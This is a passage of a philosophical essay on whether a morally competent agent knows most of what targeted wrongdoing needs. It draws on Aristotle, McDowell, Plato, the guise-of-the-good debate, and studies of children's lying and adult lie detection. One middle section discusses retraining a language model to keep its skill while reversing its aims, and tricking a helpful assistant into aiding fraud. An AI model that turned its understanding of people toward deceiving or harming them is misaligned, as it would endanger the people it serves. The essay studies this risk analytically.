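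Drefcinski defends the tie between practical wisdom and the virtues. Critics often object that nobody could have practical wisdom if it required every virtue, but he replies that Aristotle meant the wise person to be someone who could actually exist. Virtue comes in degrees, so a wise person might be further along in courage than in temperance. This makes Aristotle's view more believable but less reassuring, because a standard that more people can meet guarantees less about them. A wise person who is only fairly temperate could still fail where temperance is needed, and it is hard to see how the argument from the *Eudemian Ethics* would rule that out.

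### If virtue is a skill after all

Aristotle says that practical wisdom is not a craft, yet the encyclopedia article *Aristotle's Ethics* says that he regards the virtues of character as "complex rational, emotional and social skills". Both claims can be true if a skill doesn't have to be a craft in his sense. Several modern philosophers have also compared virtue to skill. Julia Annas, in *Intelligent Virtue* (2011), argues that people learn virtue much as they learn a practical skill. A learner has to understand what her teacher is doing and aim to improve on it, instead of copying it by rote. Matt Stichter, in *The Skillfulness of Virtue* (2018), goes further and argues that virtues are skills, using psychological research on how people become experts.

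One standard objection to the view that virtues are skills is that deliberate error counts against a person's virtue but not against her skill. A chess master who throws a game is still a chess master, but someone who betrays a friend on purpose has shown a lack of loyalty, however well she understands friendship. Linda Zagzebski, who rejects the view that virtues are skills, holds that a virtue includes a characteristic motive and a skill need not.

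One reply is that deliberate error looks bad in some skilled work too. A surgeon who botches an operation on purpose can't defend herself by saying she could have done it properly. But that defence fails because she has broken a commitment to her patient, and nobody would conclude that she can't operate.

Annas and Stichter can both accept this, because both think that a virtuous person must be committed to good ends as well as skilled. Their answer preserves the comparison between virtue and skill, but it means that the skill might survive the loss of the commitment. Whether it would survive depends on how far the commitment shaped the skill. A pianist who stops loving music can still play well for years, whereas a friend who stops caring about you may soon forget your birthday.

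### How knowledge of wrongdoing could stay unused

Suppose Ruth manages her elderly father's affairs. She knows he is terrified of care homes and would sign his house over to her if she hinted that he might have to move into one. She is a good daughter and will never give him that hint. Philosophers have given several accounts of what might stop her from using this knowledge, and the accounts differ on what would have to change before she used it.

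John McDowell developed one of them in two papers of the late 1970s, "Are Moral Requirements Hypothetical Imperatives?" and "Virtue and Reason". He thinks that once a virtuous person sees clearly what a situation requires, the reasons for doing wrong carry no weight at all, rather than being outweighed by the reasons for doing right. He calls this *silencing*. Ruth could use the money, and on another occasion this would be a good reason to do something, but here it gives her no reason to do wrong.

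Silencing doesn't make Ruth ignorant of what the house is worth or how to get it. McDowell says a temperate person may enjoy physical pleasure as much as anyone, and should vividly appreciate the pleasure he is passing up. To use what she knows about the house, Ruth would have to stop seeing her father's situation as she does now, perhaps because debt or resentment had clouded her view.

On McDowell's demanding view, a daughter who was strongly tempted by the house but resisted would have only an approximation to virtue. Aristotle is kinder to people like her and praises the strong-willed person who overcomes powerful bad desires. She too would leave her knowledge unused, but only as long as she kept resisting the temptation.

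In "Moral Incapacity" (1993), Bernard Williams discusses people who consider doing something terrible and conclude "I can't". He distinguishes this from physical inability and from the kind of psychological block that makes some people unable to touch a spider. Ruth could easily say the sentence about care homes. Her "I can't" expresses what she cares about, and she could reach it by deliberating.

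On this account, she may know every detail of the plan and may even have gone through it in her mind before finding that she couldn't carry it out. She could use the knowledge only if her character changed or turned out not to be what she thought it was. People do sometimes say sincerely that they could never do something, and then do it when they need money.

Harry Frankfurt's "Rationality and the Unthinkable" (1988) discusses cases in which a person is unable to will an action. In one example, from Anthony Trollope's novel *The Eustace Diamonds*, Lord Fawn wants evidence about his fiancée's conduct with another man and arranges to question a servant who has seen them together. He has a motive and an opportunity, but once the conversation begins he can't bring himself to continue. Frankfurt distinguishes this from a phobia because the person endorses his aversion and wants to keep it.

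An unthinkable action, in this sense, is one that a person can't bring himself to do, though he can think about it. (Whether good people think of wrong options at all is a different question, which experiments can test.) If cheating her father is unthinkable for Ruth, she still knows how to do it. She couldn't bring herself to do it unless her will changed, and she would presumably refuse a pill that would change it. Unthinkability has no special connection with goodness, since a snob may find it unthinkable to eat with his cook.

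So each of these accounts leaves Ruth's knowledge unchanged. They describe her disposition, and none implies that she would be bad at cheating her father if she tried. They also need to cover more than cheating, since inert knowledge plays no part in the choice of means either. A good account has to rule out hinting at a care home to get him to see a doctor, which many loving daughters have probably done.

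### Does seeing that something is wrong supply a motive?

McDowell's account is one version of *internalism*, the view that moral judgement itself motivates. In its simplest form, anyone who sincerely judges that an act would be wrong must have at least some motive not to do it. Michael Smith defends a weaker form in *The Moral Problem* (1994), on which a person who makes the judgement either has the motive or is practically irrational. This allows for someone so depressed that she sees what she ought to do but can't care.

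Opponents such as David Brink reply that an amoralist, who knows what is wrong but is indifferent to it, seems possible. Internalists usually answer that such a person uses "wrong" only to mean "what other people call wrong." Both sides have cited psychopathic offenders as evidence.

If internalism is true, no agent can have complete moral judgement without any moral motive. That would limit how a good agent could turn bad, but less than it seems to, because the motive may be weak and a stronger one may outweigh it. More importantly, a swindler doesn't need moral judgement. To get the house, Ruth's wicked brother has to know that a hint about care homes will terrify their father, but he doesn't have to judge that terrifying him is wrong.

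Aristotle also noticed that people can judge well about practical matters without being moved to act. He distinguishes practical wisdom from "intelligence", as the Standard Ebooks edition translates it, which deals with the same questions. Practical wisdom directs action, while intelligence is only for judging, for example when someone listens to another person's account and sees what is right about it. A listener of this kind could be very perceptive about Ruth's father without intending to help or harm him.

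### Is this only about the word "virtue"?

A sceptic could accept nearly everything so far and say that it only settles how we use the word "virtue". If a kind man turns to fraud, Aristotle will say that he no longer has the virtue of kindness, and Augustine will say that he isn't using virtue at all. Both may be right, but the man still has his cleverness and everything he learned about people while he was kind, and anyone who could remove his virtue could use them.

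Thrasymachus makes a similar claim in Plato's *Republic*, that no craftsman or ruler, strictly speaking, ever makes a mistake. Nawar explains that on this view, anyone who tries to do something and fails has lost the relevant knowledge, and so lacks the skill at that moment. But if a surgeon amputates the wrong leg, the patient is harmed just as much whether or not the surgeon counts as a doctor at that moment.

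The best reply is that virtue and cleverness can't be separated so neatly. On McDowell's view, a kind person's sensitivity to other people's feelings is a single state of both perceiving and being moved. Because Ruth cares whether her father is happy, she notices that he has gone quiet. If she stopped caring, she would also start to miss things, and within a year she might know very little about him. Taking away her motive would therefore damage the perception that a wrongdoer wants to exploit.

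Aristotle gives this some support. He says, in the Standard Ebooks translation, that a man corrupted by pleasure or pain "straightway loses sight of the principle" of his actions. But in the same passage he says that pleasure and pain spoil only judgements about what to do. They don't affect, for example, the judgement that the angles of a triangle equal two right angles.

Ruth's judgement that her father is terrified of care homes is a factual one, and she could go on believing it after she had stopped treating it as a reason to be gentle. On Aristotle's account, corruption would destroy her grasp of that reason, but it wouldn't obviously affect her memory of what frightens him or which drawer has the deeds in it.

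The reply also works much better if someone only removes the good motive than if they replace it with a bad one. An indifferent daughter stops paying attention to her father, but a greedy one may watch him more closely, because she needs to know when he is tired, whom he has been talking to and whether he suspects anything. She will probably miss anything unrelated to the house, and he may stop confiding in her if he senses the change. But swindlers often notice hesitation, so concern for a person can't be the only thing that makes someone pay attention to him.

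The philosophical argument casts some doubt on the inversion claim but does not refute it. It makes it plausible that some agents, like the hospice nurse who turned cruel, would soon know too little about people to harm them effectively. But it doesn't show that this is true of every morally competent agent, and it might not be true of one that learned about people mainly from books.

### An agent that other people can retrain

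In the *Eudemian Ethics*, Aristotle asks what could divert practical wisdom, but he considers only knowledge, virtue and appetite within one person's soul. He doesn't consider another person who can directly change what the agent wants.

This omission is reasonable for human beings. Other people can corrupt us, but only through what we see and hear, usually over a long time, and they can't choose exactly what we will keep. Aristotle even says that nobody who has acquired practical wisdom can lose it. But a language model's developer can fine-tune it no matter how wise it is, and so can anyone else who has a copy they can train.

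Aristotle would have a good answer to one version of this worry. If a developer retrains a wise model into a cruel one, the model hasn't misused its wisdom, because it no longer has any. He could say the same of a good man who becomes violent after a brain injury. So retraining doesn't refute the claim that nobody acts badly from virtue. But it removes most of the reassurance that claim offers, because the retrained model's victims are still harmed, like the patient who lost the wrong leg.

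Retraining is also targeted, whereas a blow to the head damages whatever it happens to hit. A trainer can try to change a model's ends and keep its skill, and if the first attempt ruins both, she can go back to the original copy and try again, which nobody can do with Ruth. Even if concern and perception usually go together, the trainer needs only one attempt that removes the concern and leaves the perception.

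The accounts of inert knowledge don't close this gap, because they all describe how an agent responds to its own reasons. Suppose a model found manipulation unthinkable in Frankfurt's sense, and endorsed its aversion so firmly that it would never agree to lose it. A trainer wouldn't need the model's agreement to try to remove the aversion. McDowell's account of silencing explains why a virtuous person who sees her situation clearly doesn't treat greed as a reason to act, but a trainer can try to change how the model sees its situation.

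Someone can also exploit a good agent without changing it. A fraudster might tell an honest assistant that he wants to protect his grandmother, and ask which stories would be most likely to fool her. If the assistant reasonably believes him, it may act well in answering. Aquinas could still say that it did nothing bad from virtue, but the fraudster has used its kindness, much as a man who fakes hardship uses his sister's generosity. So "no one uses virtue badly" applies at most to the person who has the virtue.

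## What a wrongdoer must know and what a good agent must know

How much harm someone could do by retraining or fooling a good agent depends on how much of a wrongdoer's work the agent already knows how to do. That work has at least four parts: knowing what would harm or wrong the particular victim, finding a means of doing it, carrying it out, and avoiding getting caught.

Suppose Colin wants to drive Helen out of the accounts department where they both work. He knows she once made an expensive mistake and has dreaded another ever since, so he decides to put small errors into the spreadsheets she signs off. He has to keep this up for weeks while eating lunch with her, and keep his name out of the file history.

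### How much of this does a good colleague know?

A decent colleague also knows about Helen's mistake, which is why he doesn't joke about it. But a rough and cautious boundary is enough for him, because he can avoid the whole subject without knowing which remark would make her resign. Colin needs to know how large an error would frighten her, and whether she would blame herself or check the file. Similarly, a host whose guest is allergic to nuts can leave them out of every dish, whereas a poisoner would want to know how much would harm her and whether she carries an adrenaline pen.

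But if Helen's manager is too cautious about upsetting her to ever criticise her work, she won't get any better at it. A good manager has to learn where criticism stops helping Helen and starts to crush her, and Colin would like to know the same thing. Doctors face the same problem with drugs whose useful dose is not far below a dangerous one. So moral competence seems to require precise knowledge of harm mainly where helping someone means coming close to harming them.

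Finding means is a more mixed case. Aristotle would expect a good colleague to be clever, but general cleverness is different from knowing particular ways to hurt people. The manager could protect Helen by having two people check every file, without wondering how someone might tamper with one. But an auditor whose job is to catch people like Colin has to think of his methods.

Carrying out the plan takes nerve, patience and the ability to lie to Helen's face. Good people need nerve and patience about as often as bad people do, and many learn to hide what they feel, as a nurse does in front of a frightened patient. They get much less practice at keeping up a lie for weeks with someone who has begun to ask questions. But they often have the victim's trust, which might help Colin more than any skill, although it isn't a kind of knowledge.

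Of the skills a wrongdoer needs, avoiding discovery is the one moral competence requires least, since someone who has done nothing wrong has little to hide. There are exceptions, such as families who hid refugees from a murderous government and had to deceive the police for years. But nobody would say that a person lacked moral competence because she didn't know how to alter a file history.

According to the knowledge claim, a good agent knows *most* of what targeted wrongdoing requires. This is plausible for an auditor, a nurse or a close friend, but doubtful for an ordinarily decent person who avoids anything close to wrongdoing, and for any crime in which the hard part is avoiding detection.

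### Three agents reversed

The difference between a rough boundary and precise knowledge also matters if someone reverses an agent's aims. In a hypothetical case, an agent can do any one of five things to a person, worth +8, +3, 0, −2 and −9 to that person.

- The *ranker* knows the order of all five, and does the one worth +8. Reversed, it does the one worth −9.
- The *rule-keeper* knows only that the last two are off limits. It picks at random among the other three, for a mean of about +3.7. Reversed, it picks at random between the two forbidden actions, for a mean of −5.5.
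- The *creature of habit* has only the habit of doing the first action, so it also scores +8. Reversed, it does anything except that action, and the mean of the other four is −2.

Before the reversal, nobody could tell the ranker from the creature of habit by watching them, because both do the best thing every time. Afterwards, the ranker always does the worst thing available, while the creature of habit does no harm half the time. So how far someone can invert an agent depends on the form its competence takes, and its good conduct may tell us very little about that. A ranking can be turned upside down, but a single habit can only be broken. (A robot that chooses by scoring predicted outcomes with an evaluator is a ranker in this sense.)

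The illustration makes wrongdoing look easier than it is, because the agents are given their five options, whereas Colin had to think of the spreadsheets himself. It also gives the ranker more knowledge than a good agent needs. To do the best thing, an agent only has to know that +8 beats the rest, and it can reject −2 and −9 without finding out which is worse. If an agent that had never compared those two were reversed, it would be no better than the rule-keeper at finding the worst option.

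### Which of the three is morally competent?

A good agent sometimes needs to know that −9 is worse than −2. If the three harmless actions are unavailable, the ranker takes the action worth −2, while the rule-keeper has no way to choose.

The same is true when an agent has to take risks. A coin toss between +8 and −2 is worth +3 on average, so it is better than an action worth 0, but a toss between +8 and −9 is worth −0.5 on average, so it is worse. To choose correctly, an agent has to know roughly how bad each outcome is, and ranking the outcomes isn't enough. Wasson and colleagues ran a less demanding test of whether language models' choices between wrongs fitted a single ranking.

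The creature of habit fails much sooner. If its habit is to tell patients their diagnosis at once, it will tell even a patient who has asked not to hear hers yet. It did well before only because its circumstances suited its habit, so it was not morally competent even then.

The rule-keeper is harder to judge. If it has only memorized that two particular actions are off limits, it won't be able to judge a new one. But if it can recognize that an unfamiliar action is also off limits, it must be picking out something that matters morally. That seems enough for a modest kind of competence. Many decent people may be like this, knowing what they mustn't do to others without having thought much about which of those things would be worst.

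Reversing a modestly competent rule-keeper would produce a rather unreliable wrongdoer, which seems to count against the inversion claim. But another small change, telling the reversed rule-keeper that the last action is worse than the one before it, would bring it all the way down to −9.

An agent that copes well with dilemmas and risks needs something close to the full set of values, so the knowledge claim becomes more plausible the more we ask of a morally competent agent. Developers therefore face a trade-off, because a rule-following agent would do less damage if someone reversed it but would be less useful when every option is bad.

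### Plato's judge and Plato's rogue

Plato thought knowledge of good and knowledge of bad were asymmetrical, whereas the single scale for the five actions treats them as the same sort of knowledge. In Book 3 of the *Republic*, Socrates' companion Glaucon suggests that the best judges, like the best doctors, will be those who have dealt with all sorts of people. Socrates agrees about doctors, and even thinks it helps them to have been ill, because they treat the body with the mind. But a judge "rules soul with soul", and if he grew up practising every kind of wrong, he has corrupted the soul he judges with. The good judge should therefore be an old man who learned about injustice late, by studying it in other people as "an alien thing in alien souls".

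Socrates contrasts the good judge with a cunning man who has done many wrongs and understands other people by looking inside himself. This man is sharp among his own kind, but he looks stupid among good people, because he distrusts them when he shouldn't and has no pattern in himself by which to recognise a sound character. Socrates concludes that a vicious person can never know both virtue and vice, whereas a virtuous person, with education, comes to know both.

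There is some truth in this. A crook who thinks everyone can be bribed will eventually try to bribe a clerk who reports him. But Socrates also admits that good people are easy to deceive when they are young, so on his own account being good isn't enough to know about wrongdoing, which takes years to learn. Shorey, the translator, cites George Eliot's novel *Adam Bede*, whose narrator doubts that higher natures automatically understand lower ones and thinks they learn to do so by hard experience.

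The old judge also has only an observer's knowledge of wrongdoing. He may have heard five hundred fraud cases, but every defendant had been caught, so the trials may have taught him little about how to get away with fraud.

Plato's other portrait of a wrongdoer, in Book 7 of the *Republic*, is more worrying. Socrates describes a clever rogue with a keen eye, whose paltry soul sees perfectly well how to get what it wants. The cleverer he is, the more harm he does. Socrates says that wisdom never loses its power, but becomes useful or harmful depending on which way it is turned. With the right training from childhood, he says, the same eye would have seen the truth just as sharply.

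This comes close to describing inversion, but Socrates imagines turning a bad man good, and a whole childhood of training is a large change.

The two passages are compatible if they concern different things. The rogue sees means and effects, but if the passage about the judge is right, he can't see what makes a good person good. He may know that a certain widow gives money to anyone who mentions her late husband's regiment, without seeing anything admirable in her loyalty. He will sometimes be wrong about her. For instance, he might expect her to keep quiet out of embarrassment when she goes to the police to protect the other widows. His ignorance of virtue is a handicap, but probably a small one in most kinds of fraud, because a swindler doesn't have to be right about everyone.

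### Is an evil person a saint in reverse?

Several philosophers have held that an evil person is the mirror image of a moral saint. If they are right, the inversion claim would be much easier to believe. *Moral Saints, Moral Monsters, and the Mirror Thesis*, by Barry, discusses several versions of the idea, the simplest of which comes from Colin McGinn. He imagines two species. Members of one feel pleasure at another's pleasure and pain at another's pain, and members of the other feel the reverse. Both would have to be equally good at noticing what others feel. Barry objects that a torturer who has grown too bored to enjoy his work isn't obviously a better man than before.

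Haybron (2002) argues in *Moral Monsters and Saints* that evil people differ from others with moral failings because they are consistently vicious. They lack concern for others and nothing good moves them to any significant extent, whereas a saint is almost perfectly aligned with the good. Barry thinks that lacking virtue is not enough to make someone evil. The people Rousseau imagines in the state of nature have no virtues, but they also have no vices, because they don't know what it is to be good. In Barry's version, saints have extremely virtuous traits and evil people have extremely vicious ones.

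Luke Russell rejects the mirror thesis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Evil*, he argues that saints are admirable in every respect, while some clearly evil people have courage, commitment and loyalty, which help them achieve their immoral goals. Barry replies that real candidates for sainthood, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, had moral flaws too, so an evil person can have a few admirable traits and still be the mirror image of a saint.

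Barry may well be right about how to use the words "saint" and "evil", but Russell's observation matters more for the inversion claim. Reversing every trait of a brave, patient and careful woman would produce an impatient, careless coward. So a complete mirror image of a saint would probably be terrible at targeted wrongdoing. A competent wrongdoer would need the woman's ends reversed but her courage and patience left intact. This change is in one way smaller than reversing everything, but it is also more selective, and it works only if her ends can be separated from the rest of her character.

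Some of the worst people in history don't fit the description of reversed sympathy. Archer (2016), in *Evil and Moral Detachment*, argues that evil people have cut themselves off from the moral concerns that saints have made part of who they are. One of his examples is Franz Stangl, the commandant of the Treblinka death camp, who told the journalist Gitta Sereny that he had forced unwelcome thoughts away by concentrating on his work.

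Stangl could oversee mass murder while trying not to think about the people he was murdering. Colin can't be detached in that way, because he has to pay close attention to Helen to find what would hurt her most. Targeted wrongdoing usually requires attention to the victim, even if the wrongdoer is detached from moral concerns.

### Doing wrong because it is wrong

Eve Garrard's version of the mirror thesis reverses McDowell's idea of silencing. On her account, the reasons against doing wrong carry no weight for an evil person. Archer objects that this leaves out Satan in Milton's *Paradise Lost*, who says "Evil be thou my Good". To do evil on purpose, Satan has to see which moral reasons are present, so that he can act against them.

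Archer also mentions the doctor in William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice* who makes a mother choose which of her two children will escape the gas chamber. The narrator guesses that the doctor wanted to commit the worst sin he could imagine. If so, he needed an idea of sin and had to understand what would destroy a mother.

Many philosophers have doubted that anyone can want such a thing. On an old view known as the *guise of the good*, people want only what they see as good in some way. In *Intention*, Elizabeth Anscombe applied this view to Milton's Satan, who might say that goodness is slavish and that he values evil for the freedom of refusing to submit. Oderberg (2015) notes in *All for the Good* that her remarks set off an intense debate, in which philosophers disagree even about whether the thesis concerns actions, intentions, reasons or desires.

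Another famous test case comes from Augustine, who stole some pears as a boy and later wrote that he had loved the wrong itself. According to Schmid, in *The Guise of the Bad in Augustine's Pear Theft*, most scholars since Aquinas have thought that Augustine goes on to explain the theft as a pursuit of something good after all. But he gives two such explanations, and they seem to exclude each other.

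Michael Stocker challenged the guise of the good in "Desiring the Bad" (1979), arguing that an act can attract us because we believe it is bad, or despite that belief. Barry (2009), in *Two Dogmas of Moral Psychology*, stresses the difference between these. A smoker may want a cigarette that she knows is bad for her, but she could still see the pleasure as good, so her desire is compatible with the guise of the good. Someone who wanted a thing she thought bad, and saw nothing good in it, would be a counterexample, even if its badness wasn't what attracted her. Wanting something *because* it is bad is stranger still, and Barry doesn't assume that it is possible. He notes that a Satan who wanted bad things for their badness should presumably also want to turn down ice cream and get punched in the face.

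In *The Guise of the Good*, Velleman (1992) defends the stranger possibility by comparing desire with belief. Belief aims at truth, which is why nobody can believe "I am five inches taller than I really am". Desire doesn't aim at truth. A person can't desire what seems impossible or has already happened, but Velleman sees no reason to think that desire also aims at what is worth having. Small children want things long before they understand what it means for something to be worth wanting.

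Velleman's main example is a man in despair who smashes crockery because it seems an utterly worthless thing to do. If the man thought it might make him feel better, he would avoid it. Velleman finds Anscombe's Satan "rather sappy" because that Satan still pursues liberty and glory. He thinks a proper Satan would want what he correctly judges to be unworthy.

The case of the crockery is fairly convincing, though a defender of the old view could say that the man sees some good in acting on his mood. It is harder to imagine a long and careful campaign against one victim motivated only by the thought that it is wrong. If Velleman is right, an agent could recognise every moral reason and use that knowledge to choose which wrongs to commit, so moral knowledge alone would be no protection. If Anscombe is right, the agent would also need to see something attractive in wrongdoing, such as freedom,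 but that requirement wouldn't add much protection.

Whoever is right, a wrongdoer like Satan needs to know much of what a morally competent agent knows. He has to know that reading a friend's diary in secret is wrong and that reading it with her permission isn't, or he might do something innocent when he means to do wrong.

Most wrongdoers don't need this knowledge. Colin wants Helen's job, and like Ruth's wicked brother he can exploit his victim's fear without judging that this is wrong. He also has no reason to choose the action worst for her if a milder one will get him the job. Even if he acted from spite and wanted her to feel betrayed, he would only need to know what *she* counts as a betrayal, just as an anthropologist can know a community's taboos without sharing any of them.

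So most targeted wrongdoers need to know what effects their actions will have, but they don't need moral concepts. Only someone who does wrong because it is wrong needs both. Good people may not often think in moral terms either. Archer uses Vanessa Carbonell's example of the physician Paul Farmer, who devoted himself to providing health care for the poor. Farmer didn't think of this as a moral project. He wanted to help sick people, and to do that he had to know what was hurting them.

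## Experiments on people: understanding others and thinking of wrong options

Knowing how an action will affect someone depends largely on *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people believe, want and feel. Colin uses it to find out what frightens Helen, as does a decent colleague who wants to avoid frightening her. Psychologists can teach children some of this ability and then observe how the children use it.

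### Teaching children about other minds

Some three-year-olds don't lie even when a lie would win them a prize. *Earlier false belief understanding predicts later lie-telling behavior in preschool children* (Wang, Gao and Shao, 2024) describes a hiding game that psychologists use to test this. A child hides a sticker under one of two cups while an adult's eyes are closed. The adult then asks where it is and always believes the answer. The adult takes the sticker if the child points to the cup it is under, but the child keeps it if they point to the empty cup.

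Ding and colleagues (2015), in *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, studied three-year-olds who had been unable to lie, teaching some about mental states and others about physical concepts. The first group "began to deceive consistently" in a game of this kind and were still doing so more than a month later, while the second group were significantly less inclined to lie. Both groups lied more over six consecutive days of tests after the lessons, but the children taught about mental states continued to lie more than the others. The lessons therefore seem to have sped up learning that also happens through playing the game.

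The Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie* quotes the researchers' argument that the children hadn't simply memorised what they were taught, because they used it to solve a new problem and could still do so a month later. Presumably the children had wanted the stickers all along and lacked only a way to get them. If so, the experiment gives some support to the ability claim, since they became better at deceiving people without anyone changing what they wanted.

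Bluffing in a hiding game is very different from targeted wrongdoing, though. It is hardly wrong, and the child needs no knowledge of the particular adult to point at an empty cup, because the adult would believe anything. The game also measures children's ability to deceive by whether they choose to do it. A child who keeps giving up stickers probably hasn't thought of lying, but she may instead think she ought to answer an adult's question truthfully.

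*Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar experiment on kinder lies, with nine- and ten-year-olds. A researcher gave each child a disappointing present, such as a garbage bag or a crumpled piece of paper, and said she had chosen it herself. Then she asked how the child liked it. Children who told her they liked it but told a second researcher they didn't had told a kind lie.

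Of the 115 children who started, 35 told a kind lie at the first test, so the researchers left them out. Another 14 didn't finish. Of the remaining 66, 32 had four weekly lessons about what the characters in various stories were thinking, and 34 read stories about physical events. The researchers scored understanding of minds from 0 to 8. They gave one point for a kind lie and another for backing it up with a plausible explanation. The average scores were:

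| | Before | Two weeks after | Six months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of minds, trained group | 3.88 | 6.47 | 3.81 |
| Understanding of minds, control group | 3.88 | 3.52 | 4.12 |
| Kind lies, trained group | 0 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Kind lies, control group | 0 | 0.21 | 0.44 |

Two of the stories in the lessons were about people who lie for their own gain. In one, Hong wants a turn on the swing, so she tells her friend Ming that his mother needs him at home. In the other, a beggar who is secretly rich tells a businessman that he can't afford food. Gao and colleagues had removed a story about a white lie because it was too similar to the test. So lessons that weren't about kindness, and that included two selfish lies, made children more likely to spare someone's feelings about a garbage bag. Similarly, Deng and colleagues used a list of fraudsters' tactics to train older people against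 fraud. Gao and colleagues didn't check whether the lessons also made the children better at lying for their own gain.

The result is less secure than it looks in the table. One student teacher taught all the trained children in a single class, and a different teacher taught the control group, so a livelier teacher might explain part of the gap. The test of understanding used the same types of story as the lessons, so practice with the format may explain some of the jump to 6.47. Gains in understanding explained only about 6 percent of the variation in kind lies two weeks after the lessons. By six months both effects had disappeared, and the children who understood minds better were no more likely than the others to tell a kind lie.

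The two experiments may also have changed different things. The three-year-olds seem to have gained a means to something they already wanted. A ten-year-old can surely say "yes, I like it" without lessons, so the lessons probably made the older children notice that the truth would hurt, which may have given them a reason to say it, rather than a new ability. Both are plausible effects of understanding other people better, and they fit the idea that such understanding can be used for opposite purposes.

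Caring more about other people doesn't seem to have the same effect. Gao and colleagues mention a 2023 experiment by Thiede and colleagues in which children became more empathetic but did not tell kind lies more often.

### How often children lie and how well they lie

Two meta-analyses from 2021, one by Lee and Imuta and the other by Sai and colleagues, pooled the results of earlier studies. Both found that children with a better theory of mind lie more, but the effects were small. According to Gao and colleagues, Lee and Imuta found effects of similar size for antisocial lies and kind ones. We would expect this if theory of mind helps equally with both. Although children with a better theory of mind lie more, Wang and colleagues report that they are also more helpful, more popular and less aggressive.

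The hiding game can also test kindness if someone else gets the prize. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried this with 109 children aged three to five in *Other-Benefiting Lying Behavior in Preschool Children*. Lying to help another person was correlated with *false-belief understanding*, which means knowing that people can believe things that aren't true. In a typical test of this understanding, a child sees a Band-Aid box full of crayons and is asked what a girl who hasn't looked inside will think it contains. The trick with the cups is the same whoever benefits, so this is a neater comparison than the one between stickers and garbage bags. But nobody trained these children, so the study shows only a correlation.

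Studies that follow children over time have produced conflicting results about which part of theory of mind predicts lying. Wang and colleagues tested 104 preschoolers three times, four months apart. Earlier false-belief understanding predicted later lying, but earlier lying didn't predict later false-belief understanding. Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, followed 97 slightly younger children in the same way and found that false-belief understanding didn't predict lying. Simpler kinds of understanding, such as knowing that other people can want different things, did. Perhaps younger children need only these simpler kinds to start lying.

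The small effects may not count against the ability claim, because most of this research measures how often children lie, and the claim is about how well they could lie. In a 2016 study by Williams and colleagues, which Gao and colleagues describe, primary school children who were better at reasoning about beliefs were not significantly more likely to tell a kind lie about a present, but they were better at keeping the lie up when the researcher asked further questions. If that pattern is common, counting lies will make the connection between understanding people and skill at deceiving them look weaker than it is.

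### Are good lie detectors good liars?

Socrates claimed that a skilful guardian of anything is also a skilful thief of it. In *You can't kid a kidder*, Wright, Berry and Bird (2012) tested a similar claim about lying, that people who are good at detecting lies are also good at telling them. They put 51 adults into groups of five or six strangers and first asked them privately for their opinions on questions such as whether to ban smoking in public places. The volunteers then took turns to draw a card with a topic and an instruction to lie or tell the truth about their opinion on it. Each spoke for about 20 seconds, and the others judged whether the speaker was lying. The researchers offered a £50 prize for the most believable speaker and another for the best judge.

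The judges were right only 54 percent of the time. But those who were better at spotting lies were also harder to catch lying. The correlation between the two skills was a modest 0.35, which means one accounts for about 12 percent of the variation in the other. Neither skill correlated with intelligence or with questionnaire scores for empathy, so the researchers can't say what explains the connection.

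This experiment separates ability from willingness much better than the children's games do, because instructing people to lie makes honest people show how well they can do it. Critics of laboratory research on lying often object that volunteers who lie on instruction aren't really deceiving anyone. Wright, Berry and Bird (2013) reply in *Deceptively simple* that in real life people also have to lie when they would rather not, because of a job or a family role.

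The more serious limitation is the kind of lie the game tested. The researchers say that most everyday lies are unplanned and matter little if discovered. That is a fair defence of the game as a model of everyday lying, but it doesn't cover a fraud in which someone has to deceive the same person for months. The speakers also didn't have to fit their lies to a particular victim.

Other attempts to find the connection have had mixed results. Wright, Berry and colleagues (2015), in *Good Liars Are Neither ‘Dark’ Nor Self-Deceptive*, repeated the game with 75 adults and found a stronger correlation, 0.47, although the judges as a whole did no better than chance. They also cite two earlier studies that found no relationship, but the liars and judges in those studies didn't interact. Dolan (2025), in *Dark personality traits are associated with poorer lie detection among incarcerated individuals*,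 reports a different team's later results with the game. The correlation appeared again among 60 people from the general community, but not among 80 inmates of a maximum-security prison.

The prisoners were also worse at detecting lies, and the more callous and deceitful ones were worse still. Like the other volunteers, the prisoners tended to believe what they heard, whereas Plato would have expected a cunning man to misjudge people because he trusts nobody.

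The 2015 study also measured three traits that people associate with manipulation: Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. People who scored higher on these traits did not lie better. People who thought lying more acceptable did lie slightly better, and the researchers suspect that they had practised more. If that is right, a scrupulous person may understand deception well but still be bad at it for lack of practice.

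There is decent evidence that catching lies and telling them draw on some of the same skill, at least in ordinary adults. This supports the ability claim for a person or AI whose goodness includes seeing through liars, such as an assistant that protects an old woman's savings. The support doesn't extend to good people in general, because nobody measured the volunteers' moral competence.

### Wrong options that don't come to mind

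Someone may know how to do wrong without ever considering it. Jonathan Phillips and Fiery Cushman published the best-known experiments on this in 2017. Phillips (2017) gives the example of Josh, whose car breaks down on his way to catch a flight, and asks whether it is possible for him to hail a taxi (an ordinary option), fix the car by banging on it (improbable), teleport (physically impossible), sneak onto public transport without paying (immoral) or sell his car in exchange for a ride (irrational).

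Participants judged 144 such actions. Half of the participants had 1.5 seconds for each answer, and the other half had no time limit. People who had time to think rarely called immoral or irrational actions impossible, but people in a hurry did so almost 40 percent of the time, Phillips reports in *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*, a summary for general readers in TheScienceBreaker. Time pressure made more difference for immoral actions than for irrational ones, and no real difference for ordinary actions.

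Watkins and Brandt (2019), in *The moral landscape of war*, found the same effect in a registered report, a study whose plan a journal reviews before the results are known. The effect varied with how bad the action was, for example between killing a person and torturing a child. They had predicted how it would change in stories about war, where some killing is permissible, but it didn't change that way.

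According to *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility*, a later paper from Phillips's laboratory, earlier studies found that children aged three to five go further, saying that stealing is impossible and would take magic. They say this about as often for stealing as for things that break the laws of physics.

The adults in these experiments knew that Josh could sneak onto a bus, since people said so when they had time to think. The results therefore look like evidence of inert knowledge. They are also nearly the reverse of Bernard Williams's moral incapacity, in which a person may conclude "I can't" after deliberating, because deliberation removed the "can't" in these experiments.

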